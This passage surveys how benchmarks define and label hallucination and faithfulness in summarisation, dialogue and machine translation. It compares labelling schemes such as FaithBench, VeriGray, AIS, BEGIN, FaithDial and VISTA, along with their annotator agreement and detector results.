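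The benign label covers writing "Joe Biden" for "President Biden" and describing a university's students as diverse when the passage gives only the shares of minority students and the number of countries they come from. Calling a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes "almost 3 hours" is labelled questionable. Oddly, the benign label includes conclusions that logical reasoning supports, which a standard based on entailment would count as faithful if they follow from the passage.

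Bao and colleagues started from a public leaderboard on which many models summarise the same passages. They ran five detectors on summaries from ten models in eight families and, to get difficult cases, favoured passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After a pilot, they removed passages with garbled text, as well as many about European sports because the annotators did not know the terminology. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed cases in which specialist knowledge decides the answer. The final benchmark has 750 summaries of 75 passages.

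Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans in the summaries, with two or three people on most summaries. Each summary took the worst label of any of its spans, in the order consistent, benign, questionable, unwanted. Krippendorff's alpha fell when the middle labels came in:

| Categories compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
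| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Even these figures make the labels look somewhat more reliable than they are. Alpha could be as low as 0 when the annotators first worked alone, before they discussed their disagreements.

Which labels count as hallucinations also changes how models compare. The next table shows the percentage of summaries counted as hallucinated under three rules.

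| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |

Of the ten models, Claude-3.5-Sonnet ties for third under the first rule and comes seventh under the last, because about a fifth of its summaries contained a benign addition and nothing worse. The models date from 2024 and the passages were chosen for difficulty, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

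To test detectors, Bao and colleagues counted benign summaries as faithful and questionable ones as hallucinated. Even the best detector, which splits a summary into claims and checks each with GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of only 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o with a simple prompt reached 56.2%. The scores are low partly because the summaries were chosen for disagreement among five detectors, including GPT-4o, and when detectors disagree, at least one must be wrong. For nine of the 13 detectors tested, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations passed as consistent, so benign and questionable summaries account for less than 30% of their errors.

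### VeriGray's decision tree

Ding and colleagues wanted to define the middle ground more sharply. Their benchmark, VeriGray, uses a decision tree to label individual sentences of a summary. Here, D stands for the document, E for knowledge of the outside world and s for the sentence.

1. If s states no fact, as with "Would you like to learn more?", it is **No-Fact**.
2. If the document implies s (D ⊨ s), the sentence is faithful. It is **Explicitly-Supported** if every event, relation and state in it has an equivalent in the document, and **Implicitly-Supported** otherwise.
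3. If the document implies that s is false (D ⊨ ¬s), it is **Contradicting**.
4. If the document leaves s open but implies it when combined with outside knowledge (D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s), it is **Out-Dependent**.
5. If the document leaves s open and outside knowledge does not help (D ∪ E ⊭ s), it is **Fabricated**.

A sentence is **Ambiguous** if it or the document has several readings that lead to different labels. Annotators keep all of those labels. The two grey classes, Out-Dependent and Ambiguous, roughly match the four kinds of ambiguity that Seo and colleagues (2025) found in fact-checking benchmarks.

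| Label | In the document | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | Officials opened a jet's "black box" in Moscow on Friday | The same, in nearly the same words |
| Implicitly-Supported | Osaka, like Eugene, got a world championships without bidding | This is not the first time it has happened |
| Contradicting | The fight is José Aldo's eighth title defence | It is Conor McGregor's eighth |
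| Fabricated | Five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record | One golfer equalled it with two |
| Out-Dependent | Nicklaus has six green jackets | He has won the Masters six times |
| Ambiguous | Protests in 2007 led to a factory's relocation | It moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007" |

In the last row, "in 2007" may date the protests, which the document supports, or the move, which it does not.

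The definitions assume that D and E never contradict each other. If D and E did, the definitions would fail, because in standard logic contradictory premises imply everything. Bao and colleagues illustrate unfaithfulness with an imagined passage containing the claim that water has a smell. If VeriGray included that passage, any sentence that the passage neither implied nor contradicted would count as Out-Dependent.

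The formula for Out-Dependent also covers conclusions that follow from outside knowledge alone, which the green jacket example does not show. If a reliable web page confirms that a charity runs the clinic, output (f) is Out-Dependent, like (b); otherwise, it is Fabricated. The class therefore includes both small inferences from the source and true additions that have little to do with it.

Ding and colleagues reused documents and some summaries from FaithBench, discarded the old labels, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. This gave 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students labelled them, using web searches where the document was not enough. For every Out-Dependent sentence, they had to cite a page from a source such as Wikipedia or a mainstream news site.

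About 61% of the sentences were Explicitly-Supported and 13% Implicitly-Supported. Another 15% were unfaithful, mostly Fabricated, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. Out-Dependent sentences made up about 9%, or about 8% when averaged across models. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% fell into the grey classes, so a benchmark that counted grey sentences as errors would give it a rate of about 22%. The documents come from a benchmark built to be difficult, so GPT-5's unfaithful rate may be lower than 6% on ordinary documents.

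### How detectors handle the grey sentences

Ding and colleagues scored detectors in two ways. The first leaves out the grey and No-Fact sentences and measures how well the detector classifies the rest as faithful or unfaithful. The second includes the grey sentences and measures ranking loss. The labels are ordered from Contradicting up to Explicitly-Supported, and for each pair of sentences with different labels, the detector gets one penalty point for reversing the order and half a point for a tie. The loss is the average penalty, which is 0% for a perfect ranking and about 50% for guessing.

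| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) | F1 for unfaithful (%) | Ranking loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 83.6 | 73.5 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 70.4 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 33.4 |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |

GPT-5 does much better here than detectors did on FaithBench, but the comparison isn't fair because the first two columns exclude the sentences that people find hardest to classify. The ranking losses look worse than they are because each detector can only output "faithful" or "unfaithful" in this test, so it must tie many pairs. Based on the share of each label, even a detector that perfectly separated supported sentences from all the others would have a loss of roughly 17%.

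When the models could choose among VeriGray's own labels, they missed most of the grey sentences, and GPT-5 with retrieval mainly mistook Out-Dependent sentences for faithful ones. Retrieval made GPT-5's Out-Dependent labels more precise but did not help it find more Out-Dependent sentences. The retrieval also had an unusual advantage, because it searched the pages that the annotators had saved as evidence. GPT-5 with retrieval labelled over 60% of sentences Explicitly-Supported, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated, so a person could concentrate on checking the rest.

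### Are FaithBench's labels too subjective?

Ding and colleagues argue that the labels "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently. They say much the same of AIS, a widely used annotation framework that relies on an idealised "generic hearer". FaithBench's figures partly support them, and Bao and colleagues concede that agreement on the two labels is low. The definitions make disagreement likely, because whether an addition is welcome depends on the reader, and a questionable span is defined as one that people would label differently.

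As evidence, Ding and colleagues relabel four FaithBench sentences, with mixed results. One is the Fabricated sentence from the golf story, which was included in FaithBench even though sports passages were supposed to be removed. One annotator had called it benign and two questionable, which was clearly a mistake because the record belonged to all five holes-in-one. The annotators also labelled "the 2014 Man Booker Prize shortlist" consistent, although the passage says only that it was the prize's 46th year. Out-Dependent does seem a better label for that sentence.

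Ding and colleagues' label is less convincing in a third case. A passage reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all called the change unwanted, but Ding and colleagues call it Ambiguous because of the word "its". The natural reading is that Turkey meant its own airspace, so the annotators' label seems at least as good.

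Four chosen cases cannot show that VeriGray's labels are more consistent overall. Testing that would require separate teams to label the same sentences under both sets of definitions. Annotators can also make mistakes under formal definitions, because they still have to decide what a document implies. Ding and colleagues thank a reader who corrected dozens of annotation errors in their data. VeriGray's classes also don't replace every use of the questionable label. For example, "almost 3 hours" needs no outside knowledge and has only one reading, but annotators may still disagree about whether it is close enough to the source.

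### Knowing the language and knowing the world

VeriGray's central distinction depends on separating knowledge of the world from knowledge of language. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from E, including what words mean and how people use them, because every document presupposes it. This works for (c), since "year" means twelve months and the rest is arithmetic. It works less well for the green jacket, because among golf fans "winning a green jacket" is practically another way of saying "winning the Masters", much as "winning gold" means coming first at the Olympics. If that is part of the phrase's meaning, the document supports the summary. Ding and colleagues instead treat it as a fact about the world, with a Wikipedia article as evidence.

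The context makes it even harder to separate inference from outside knowledge. Cao and Wang reprint a longer version of the golf story, which sets the events in "Masters week" at Augusta National. A reader who knew nothing about golf might guess from this what the jackets were for. Whether that guess is an inference from the document or needs outside knowledge is a matter of degree.

"External knowledge" isn't sharply defined, and a very strict annotator could label "British" in the summary about Khalil Dale Out-Dependent too. VeriGray's requirement to cite a page doesn't settle when a fact is too obvious to need a citation, but it helps others see which fact an annotator relied on and challenge the label.

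### What the task allows

A model's instructions can partly settle how much outside knowledge its summary may use. VeriGray's prompt tells the model to use only the passage, so even a true Out-Dependent sentence arguably breaks the instructions. Other prompts invite background. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. Four of the prompts forbade information that was not in the source, but the fifth, for the science summaries in SciNews, asked for accessible explanations of technical terms. SciNews was the only dataset where human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, and their scores recovered when the check used outside evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that people usually add background on purpose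 while models more often invent it, so a source-only check penalises people more.

How much inference is acceptable also depends on the stakes. In *CogniBench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a scale borrowed from the law on circumstantial evidence. An inference is rational if a person could reasonably believe it, grounded if the context supports it, and unequivocal if no other reasonable interpretation exists. They suggest requiring rational inferences from fictional characters, grounded ones from general assistants, and unequivocal ones from medical or legal systems. Output (c) is probably grounded but not unequivocal, because some patients might come back. Annotators agreed on 96.2% of statements when they applied the three tests in order, compared with 91.5% when they chose a category directly, although neither figure corrects for chance agreement.

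### Labels for the two clinic outputs

| Scheme | (b) "The clinic is in the north of England." | (c) "The clinic treats nearly 5,000 patients a year." |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Wang | world knowledge | no error, if the text implies it |
| Ferracane and colleagues | exempt as common knowledge, or a world-knowledge error like "Joe Biden" | exempt as a logical inference |
| FaithBench | benign | benign for the arithmetic, questionable for "nearly" |
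| VeriGray | Out-Dependent | Implicitly-Supported, or Fabricated if the annotator thinks of returning patients |

FaithBench and VeriGray can rank the two outputs in opposite orders. If FaithBench's annotators treat "nearly 5,000" like "almost 3 hours", (c) gets the worse label, questionable, and counts as a hallucination when the benchmark scores detectors, while (b) counts as faithful. In VeriGray, (c) is faithful on the ordinary reading and (b) is doubtful. A detector that accepted (b) and flagged (c) would be right about both on FaithBench but wrong about (c) on VeriGray, whose faithful-or-unfaithful score would leave (b) out.

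## What counts as unfaithful in a conversation

Output (d), "I love hearing about new clinics!", would look odd in a summary but is an ordinary thing to say in a conversation. No text about the clinic could support it, because it describes the speaker's feelings. Greetings, questions and admissions of ignorance also contain little or nothing that a source could confirm, yet a good reply often needs them. Replies also depend on earlier turns. In "It opened in 2019", the reader can't tell what "it" refers to unless someone has already mentioned the clinic. A reply may also repeat something the user said that isn't in the source.

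Labelling rules for conversations have to cover small talk, opinions, partly supported replies and claims supported only by an earlier turn. Benchmarks differ in how they label all of these, even when they use the same conversations.

### The "according to" test

Several dialogue benchmarks take their idea of support from a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence passes if it meets four conditions:

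1. The system provides a source along with the sentence.
2. The sentence makes sense in the conversation.
3. Restated so that it makes sense on its own, it is a complete declarative statement.
4. A "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, accept the restatement with "According to the source" in front of it.

If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old", the restatement is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The reply passes if a passage gives his date of birth and the album's release date, since the hearer can do the subtraction.

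Earlier turns help establish what a reply means, but they don't count as evidence for it. In the FaithDial conversation about surfing, a reply that mentions the user's fear of sharks counts as unfaithful because the fear is not in the passage.

Questions cannot pass, because they remain questions when restated. Rashkin and colleagues leave them to future work and suggest either ignoring them or checking what they presuppose. Greetings presumably fail on the same condition. Opinions fail unless the source contains them. In one example from the annotators' instructions, a reply about the palace of Versailles calls Louis XIV "a very good person", which the passage does not support. Under the same instructions, a reply that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904" fails if the passage says only 1904.

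Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the generic hearer is an idealisation, since real annotators differ in background and expertise. Five annotators judged each reply, and two of the paper's authors also labelled 50 replies from one set of question-and-answer conversations. On that set, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 among the annotators but only 0.54 between them and the two authors. Most of the disagreements were about names. In one case, the user asked about the singer John Mayer, and the passage mostly called him "Mayer". The annotators accepted that this was the same person, but the authors did not.

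### Small talk and opinions

AIS has no label for a reply that conveys no information, but the BEGIN benchmark does. For BEGIN, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, collected about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems. Three annotators sorted each reply into one of three classes:

- **Fully attributable:** the document supports all the information in the reply.
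- **Not attributable:** the document does not support some of the information, whether or not it is true. The instructions explicitly include personal stories and opinions.
- **Generic:** the reply is too bland or vague to convey anything new, as with "Hello there!" or "I don't know about that".

The generic class exists because a system that admits ignorance is better than one that misleads. Many automatic measures reverse this order. When Dziri and colleagues scored replies by their similarity to the document, generic replies typically scored lower than unattributable ones. They also tried to separate unsupported, contradictory and off-topic replies, but found in a pilot study that the boundaries were hard to define and annotate.

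BEGIN's "generic" label differs from "neutral" in natural language inference. Output (f), "A charity runs the clinic", is neutral towards the clinic text but adds new information, so it counts as not attributable under BEGIN's instructions. When Dziri and colleagues tested detectors trained on inference data, they counted "neutral" as "generic", so a detector that correctly labelled (f) neutral would be marked wrong. This may partly explain why none of the detectors trained on standard inference data had an average F1 above 0.37.

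Annotators for *DialFact*, a benchmark by Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021), first set aside as non-verifiable any replies, such as opinions, that contain no fact Wikipedia could confirm or refute. They label the rest supported, refuted or "not enough information". In a conversation about Ireland, "I haven't been but want to!" is non-verifiable, while "I haven't been. Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?" is refuted. A question can therefore count as a claim in *DialFact*, although it could not pass the AIS test.

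Non-verifiable replies automatically get the label "not enough information", the same label given to factual claims that the evidence cannot settle. Of the 3,935 replies with that label in the test set, 1,389 are personal. A detector's score on this class thus combines how well it recognises opinions with how well it notices missing evidence. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) object in *VISTA* to the same combination in FineDialFact, a later benchmark that labels individual claims. Fan and colleagues group FineDialFact with DiaHalu because both test whether models can find hallucinations in human-annotated dialogues.

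Even people find it difficult to tell verifiable replies from unverifiable ones. DialFact's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.49 on this question. Gupta and colleagues give the example "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time", which is an opinion phrased as a fact.

### How people reply when they have a source

People seldom keep to a source when they talk. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited human-written replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. CMU-DoG consists of conversations about films and uses longer Wikipedia passages. TopicalChat covers many subjects and draws on Reddit, Wikipedia and the news.

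Two linguists judged 200 replies from each dataset against the supplied text alone. They used five labels, including one for partly supported replies and one for "uncooperative" replies, which are faithful but misleading or unhelpful in context. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Label | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 19.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
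| Partial hallucination | 42.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| Generic | 5.3 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Faithful | 24.1 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Faithful but uncooperative | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| **Either kind of hallucination** | **62.0** | **66.5** | **63.9** |

More than 60% of the human replies in each dataset contained a hallucination by the audit's definition. That definition includes opinions, feelings and personal experiences that the text does not support, and these were the most common kind. They made up 51% of hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56% in CMU-DoG and 62% in TopicalChat. If these had all counted as acceptable, the overall rates would have fallen to between 25% and 30%. This is a rough estimate, since a reply can contain both a personal remark and an unsupported fact.

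Whether partly supported replies count as unfaithful matters just as much, but mainly for one dataset. If only complete hallucinations count, the rate for Wizard of Wikipedia drops from 62.0% to 19.7%, while the rate for CMU-DoG barely changes. The three datasets therefore look about equally unfaithful when partly supported replies are counted, but very different when they are not.

Estimates for a single dataset vary too. Crowd workers found hallucinations in 74.4% of 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies, while the linguists found them in 62.0% of a random sample of 200. Chance would normally move the linguists' figure by no more than about seven points either way, so the crowd workers were probably stricter. Rashkin and colleagues found that only 15.6% of human replies in the same dataset passed the AIS test, whereas a system trained to stay close to the Wikipedia text scored 92.4%. They included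 only replies to turns containing a question mark, to avoid small talk.

These figures are weak evidence of how good the human replies were. Dziri and colleagues point out that the crowd workers who wrote the conversations had little incentive to keep to the text, and some used their own knowledge or adopted a fictional persona. Faithful replies can also be bad. In the audit, a system designed to stick to the text reduced hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia to 36.0%, but 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the text without adapting them to the conversation.

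### Should an opinion count as an error?

FaithDial objects to personal remarks because a dialogue system that learns from human conversations may claim experiences it cannot have had. In one conversation from Wizard of Wikipedia, the speaker describes "a little hidden cove near me that has great waves". This might be true if a person said it, but a bot would be making it up, and a user could take it as a recommendation.

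Dziri and colleagues therefore had FaithDial's crowd workers edit about 85% of the wizard's replies. The workers removed opinions and experiences that the snippet did not support, and expanded generic replies such as "That's nice" with facts from it. When the snippet did not answer a question, they changed the reply to say so. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset.

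However, the edited replies do not always meet FaithDial's own definition. In the surfing conversation, the new reply explains that the bot cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks and describes what surfers do. The snippet supports only the description. The workers had instructions to express sympathy, so the people who judged the replies must have exempted such remarks. That seems sensible, but the formal definition requires the snippet to entail the whole utterance.

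A benchmark with a single label for "opinion" treats three kinds of output alike, though they may deserve different treatment. An invented cove is a factual claim about the speaker's life and could mislead someone. Calling Louis XIV a good person is a judgement about the subject of the conversation, and a reader might wrongly attribute it to the source. Output (d) is closer to politeness and contains nothing about the Leeds clinic that a user could act on, although someone could still object to a bot claiming to love anything.

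### Partly supported replies

BEGIN and AIS reject a whole reply if any part lacks support. This suits a reader who needs to rely on everything in the reply, but it gives a reply with one unsupported friendly remark the same label as one that is wrong throughout. The audit's separate label for partial hallucinations avoids this, although it does not show whether the unsupported part was a friendly remark or a false claim.

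DialFact is strict about facts and lenient about opinions. A reply counts as refuted if even a small part of it is wrong, such as the name of one of the three waterfalls at Niagara. But in another example, the speaker correctly names a band that Dave Grohl belonged to and adds, "It was not one of his best groups." The annotators labelled the reply supported because the evidence confirms that he was in the band. Under BEGIN's instructions, the opinion would make the same reply not attributable.

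### Support from an earlier turn

An earlier turn can show who or what a reply refers to, or it can supply evidence for the reply's claims. Only the second use is controversial, and AIS allows the first. In a FaithDial conversation about the Chainsmokers, for example, the reply mentions that "the EDM-pop duo" had a breakthrough with a song in 2014. The document confirms the breakthrough, and the earlier conversation only identifies the duo. FaithDial originally labelled the reply unfaithful anyway, perhaps because the annotator did not use the conversation to work out who the duo was.

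In another conversation, the assistant says that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. Several turns later, it compares him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop, but the document for that turn covers only Jackson. The earlier turn would have to serve as evidence for the claim about Elvis. The claim counts as unsupported under AIS, BEGIN, the audit and FaithDial, which all assess a reply against the supplied text. Under DialFact, it would count as supported if an annotator found evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia.

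*Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023), the paper behind FADE, focuses on people, places and other entities that appear in neither the knowledge source nor the earlier conversation. This is a broader view of the source, so a name that the user introduced would be acceptable. Because the focus is on entities, an opinion that mentions nothing new should also pass, as should a greeting. Das and colleagues built training data by altering replies to add errors, much as K-FinHallu injects errors into conversations.

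Accepting earlier turns as evidence risks circularity. If the assistant invents a fact in its first turn and repeats it in its third, the first turn supports the repetition. The judge prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* accepts any claim that the earlier conversation supports, so it seems to allow such repetitions. A safer rule would count the assistant's earlier statements as evidence only if they had support when it made them.

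### VISTA's five labels

VISTA, which Lewis and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, follows roughly this safer rule. It is a procedure for checking conversations turn by turn with a language model:

1. The model breaks the assistant's turn into separate claims, using the earlier conversation to work out what words refer to. It also extracts presuppositions. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant knew.
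2. It checks each claim against the document for that turn and a store of claims from earlier turns.
3. It sorts any claim that it cannot verify into one of four classes.
4. It adds verified and subjective claims to the store and leaves out the rest.

The store includes subjective claims because a speaker may later contradict an opinion. Unsupported and contradicted claims are left out so that a made-up claim cannot be used as evidence for itself later. In the Elvis example, the model can verify the claim about his title in the later turn because the store contains it.

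The table shows the five labels, with examples from the paper and the number of claims that received each label in a human annotation study.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The document or the store supports the claim | A science park is an outdoor laboratory, as described in the document | 418 |
| Contradicted | The document or an earlier verified claim refutes it | The same park is an indoor laboratory | 8 |
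| Lacking evidence | It is factual, but the evidence does not settle it | A baseball team is the only one in Ohio | 213 |
| Out-of-scope | It is an opinion, personal experience or conversational remark | The assistant's favourite painter is Monet | 227 |
| Abstention | The speaker expresses uncertainty or declines to answer | The assistant does not know how many dog breeds exist | 22 |

VISTA's "out-of-scope" label is not clearly defined. One example in its prompt is the claim that most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern. The prompt describes this as a matter of personal preference, but a survey could test it. The label also covers "The wizard has seen the Mona Lisa", which FaithDial's designers would regard as the kind of experience a bot should not claim.

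VISTA may not count what the user says as support for a claim. It extracts claims only from the assistant's turns, and by default the model checks them without access to the conversation. If the assistant mentions the user's fear of sharks, the claim may therefore have no support in either the document or the store, even though the user has just mentioned that fear.

### Relabelling 227 turns

To compare existing labels with this scheme, Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics undergraduates relabel 227 turns from 140 conversations in AIS, BEGIN, FADE and FaithDial. A language model drafted the list of claims, and the students corrected it and gave each claim one of the five labels. This produced the 888 claims in the table.

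Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was high, at 0.832, but it covers only claims that the annotators had matched. On average, two annotators' lists shared 75% of the claims that appeared in either list.

For comparison with the original datasets, a turn counted as verifiable only if every claim in it was verified. The new labels differed from the originals in 60 of the 227 turns (26.4%). Of these 60, 52 changed from verifiable to unverifiable. The other eight changed in the opposite direction, six of them because the earlier conversation made the turn verifiable. The share of verifiable turns fell from 36% to 17%.

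Of the 52 turns newly labelled unverifiable, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims and 18 contained subjective or uncertain statements. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the earlier annotations often treated subjective content as factually correct. They add that breaking replies into claims may have made the annotators more careful, but that different instructions or a different presentation of the task could also explain the stricter labels.

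That caveat matters because the datasets were not all labelled by the same criteria. BEGIN's instructions reject opinions, so a BEGIN reply that contains one but is labelled "fully attributable" looks like an annotation mistake. FADE's rule concerns unsupported entities, so a personal remark in a FADE reply may have been labelled correctly. Lewis and colleagues do not say how the 18 turns divide between the datasets. They also chose some conversations because a model had predicted contradictions or abstentions in them, so the 26.4% is not an estimate of the error rate in the datasets as a whole.

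### What the finer labels and the store add

The relabelled claims also show how well models apply the five labels. GPT-5's label matched the human label on 81.5% of claims. It correctly labelled 175 of the 227 out-of-scope claims, and wrongly labelled 20 of the 213 claims lacking evidence as out of scope. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, made the same mistake on 105 of those 213. A benchmark that exempted opinions and used Mistral-7B as its judge would therefore also exempt about half of the unsupported facts.

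Refusals pose a different problem because the speaker may not explicitly say they are declining. When asked for a friend's email address, one assistant replied that providing it would violate the friend's privacy. VISTA extracted general claims about privacy and labelled them out-of-scope, so it missed the refusal. In a separate test, however, it correctly classified whether a response contained an abstention for 90.6% of 500 responses.

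Carrying claims forward from earlier turns made almost no difference on FaithDial. With DeepSeek-V3 as the checking model, accuracy was 81.70% with the store of claims and 81.74% without it. But FaithDial's annotators judged replies against the document alone, so a method could be marked wrong for correctly using an earlier turn. The comparison therefore cannot really show whether the store is useful.

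A test on contradictions between turns is more informative. Lewis and colleagues used 500 conversations, in half of which a speaker contradicted something they had said earlier. VISTA's default version had an F1 of only 0.35 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.25 with GPT-5. One reason is that the model is given the claims separately, which can hide how they are related. In one conversation, the assistant's brother lived in the city according to one claim and out of town according to another. Read separately, the claims could be about two different brothers, but in the conversation they were clearly about the same one.

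When the models could also read the whole conversation, F1 rose to 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.86 for GPT-5. Removing the store from this version lowered DeepSeek-V3's score to 0.50 but hardly affected GPT-5's. The store seems to help weaker models find the relevant earlier statement, which a stronger model can find unaided. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 0.89, as an ordinary LLM judge without VISTA's separate steps.

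### When the model chooses its own source

In the benchmarks described so far, someone other than the model supplies the source. HalluHard instead checks claims against the works that the model cites. The cited work must exist and match the details given, and its content must support the claim. In one example, a model claims that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cites a real paper about SimpleQA. According to that paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time, so the claim is unsupported even though the reference is accurate.

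Web search helped more with references than with content. On research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share with unsupported content fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Both models date from late 2025.

Unlike FaithDial, HalluHard can count a true claim as a hallucination because the model cited the wrong work for it. For the three subjects other than coding, the checking program extracts only claims with a reference, so greetings, opinions and uncited statements do not affect the score. A model therefore cannot lose points for (d), or for an invented claim that it never backs with a citation.

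HalluHard's conversations have three turns, with another language model asking the follow-up questions. Outside coding, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat everything earlier in the conversation as evidence. In coding, rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

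### Labels for output (d) and other hard cases

Output (d) is hard to classify even within a single scheme. Under BEGIN's instructions, annotators reject personal opinions, which would make it not attributable. But "I love hearing about new clinics!" would fit almost any conversation about a clinic and conveys nothing new about this one, so an annotator could reasonably call it generic. The audit's labels for feelings and for vague replies overlap in the same way.

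VISTA clearly labels the speaker's feelings out-of-scope. But it also extracts presuppositions, and (d) arguably presupposes that the Leeds clinic is new. The clinic opened in 2019, and whether it still counts as new is debatable, so VISTA could label this second claim either verified or lacking evidence. FineDialFact groups subjective claims with insufficiently supported ones, so it labels (d) "not enough information".

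The table compares the other schemes on (d) and on the three remaining hard cases.

| Scheme | Greeting or filler | Output (d) | Partly supported reply | Claim supported only by an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | fails, as it states nothing | not attributable | not attributable | not attributable |
| BEGIN | generic | not attributable, or generic | not attributable | not attributable |
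| Audit of three datasets | generic | hallucination, or generic | partial hallucination | hallucination |
| FaithDial | needs added facts | unfaithful | unfaithful | unfaithful by definition |
| DialFact | not enough information | not enough information | refuted if any fact is wrong; opinions ignored | depends on Wikipedia |
| FADE | no error if it names nothing new | no error | error if it adds an unsupported entity | no error if the entity appeared earlier |
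| VISTA | no claim, or out-of-scope | out-of-scope | separate label for each claim | verified if the claim is in the store |
| HalluHard (except coding) | not scored | not scored | each cited claim scored separately | depends on the cited work |

The labels in VISTA's row are finer than those used to score it on the older benchmarks. To match those datasets, Lewis and colleagues count a turn as unverifiable if any claim in it is out-of-scope, so a reply that gives the clinic's opening date correctly and then adds (d) still counts as unverifiable.

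## What counts as hallucination in translation

Output (e), "The Leeds clinic opened in 2019", is a short but acceptable summary of the clinic text, but it is a seriously defective translation because it omits the second sentence. Most summarisation benchmarks count output (a), which gives the wrong year, as an intrinsic hallucination. Translation researchers usually call this kind of error a mistranslation and tend to keep "hallucination" for output that is unconnected to the source sentence.

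### Why the word is narrower here

Almost any mistake about meaning makes a translation unfaithful, so "hallucination" would mean little more than "error" if it covered every such mistake. Researchers already had names for these mistakes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme, annotators mark each error and record its type and severity. The version in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), for instance, has separate labels for additions, omissions, over-translation (unwarranted detail) and under-translation (meaning made too vague).

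Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, put hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors. These errors seemed to need their own name because people who rely on a translation often can't read the original, so they can't tell when a fluent sentence has nothing to do with it. The paper describes hallucinations as much rarer in translation than in summarisation, possibly because translation leaves a model less freedom. Part of that difference must come from the definitions, though. Maynez and colleagues counted any unsupported span in a summary, and the same rule would find far more hallucinations in translations.

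Because these errors were so rare, some researchers provoked them. In the multilingual study, Guerreiro and colleagues added spelling mistakes, capitalisation errors or stray words to source sentences. They counted a hallucination when the original sentence received a reasonable translation but the altered one had almost no overlap with a human translation. This test measures a collapse in quality and does not directly check whether the source supports the output. Annotators still found detached content in over 85% of the hallucinations it detected.

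### Detached translations

The most influential categories come from a study of unaltered sentences, *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022). It defines a hallucination as a translation that is detached from its source, and divides hallucinations into three kinds.

| Kind | Meaning of the German source | English output |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | When the rules make a compromise impossible, this is called aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
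| Strongly detached | Bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm | A hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, near the train station |
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |

Oscillatory translations repeat words or phrases that the source does not repeat. The other two kinds, strongly detached and fully detached translations, are mostly fluent. A strongly detached translation keeps some trace of the source, such as the name "Stockholm", while a fully detached one keeps none.

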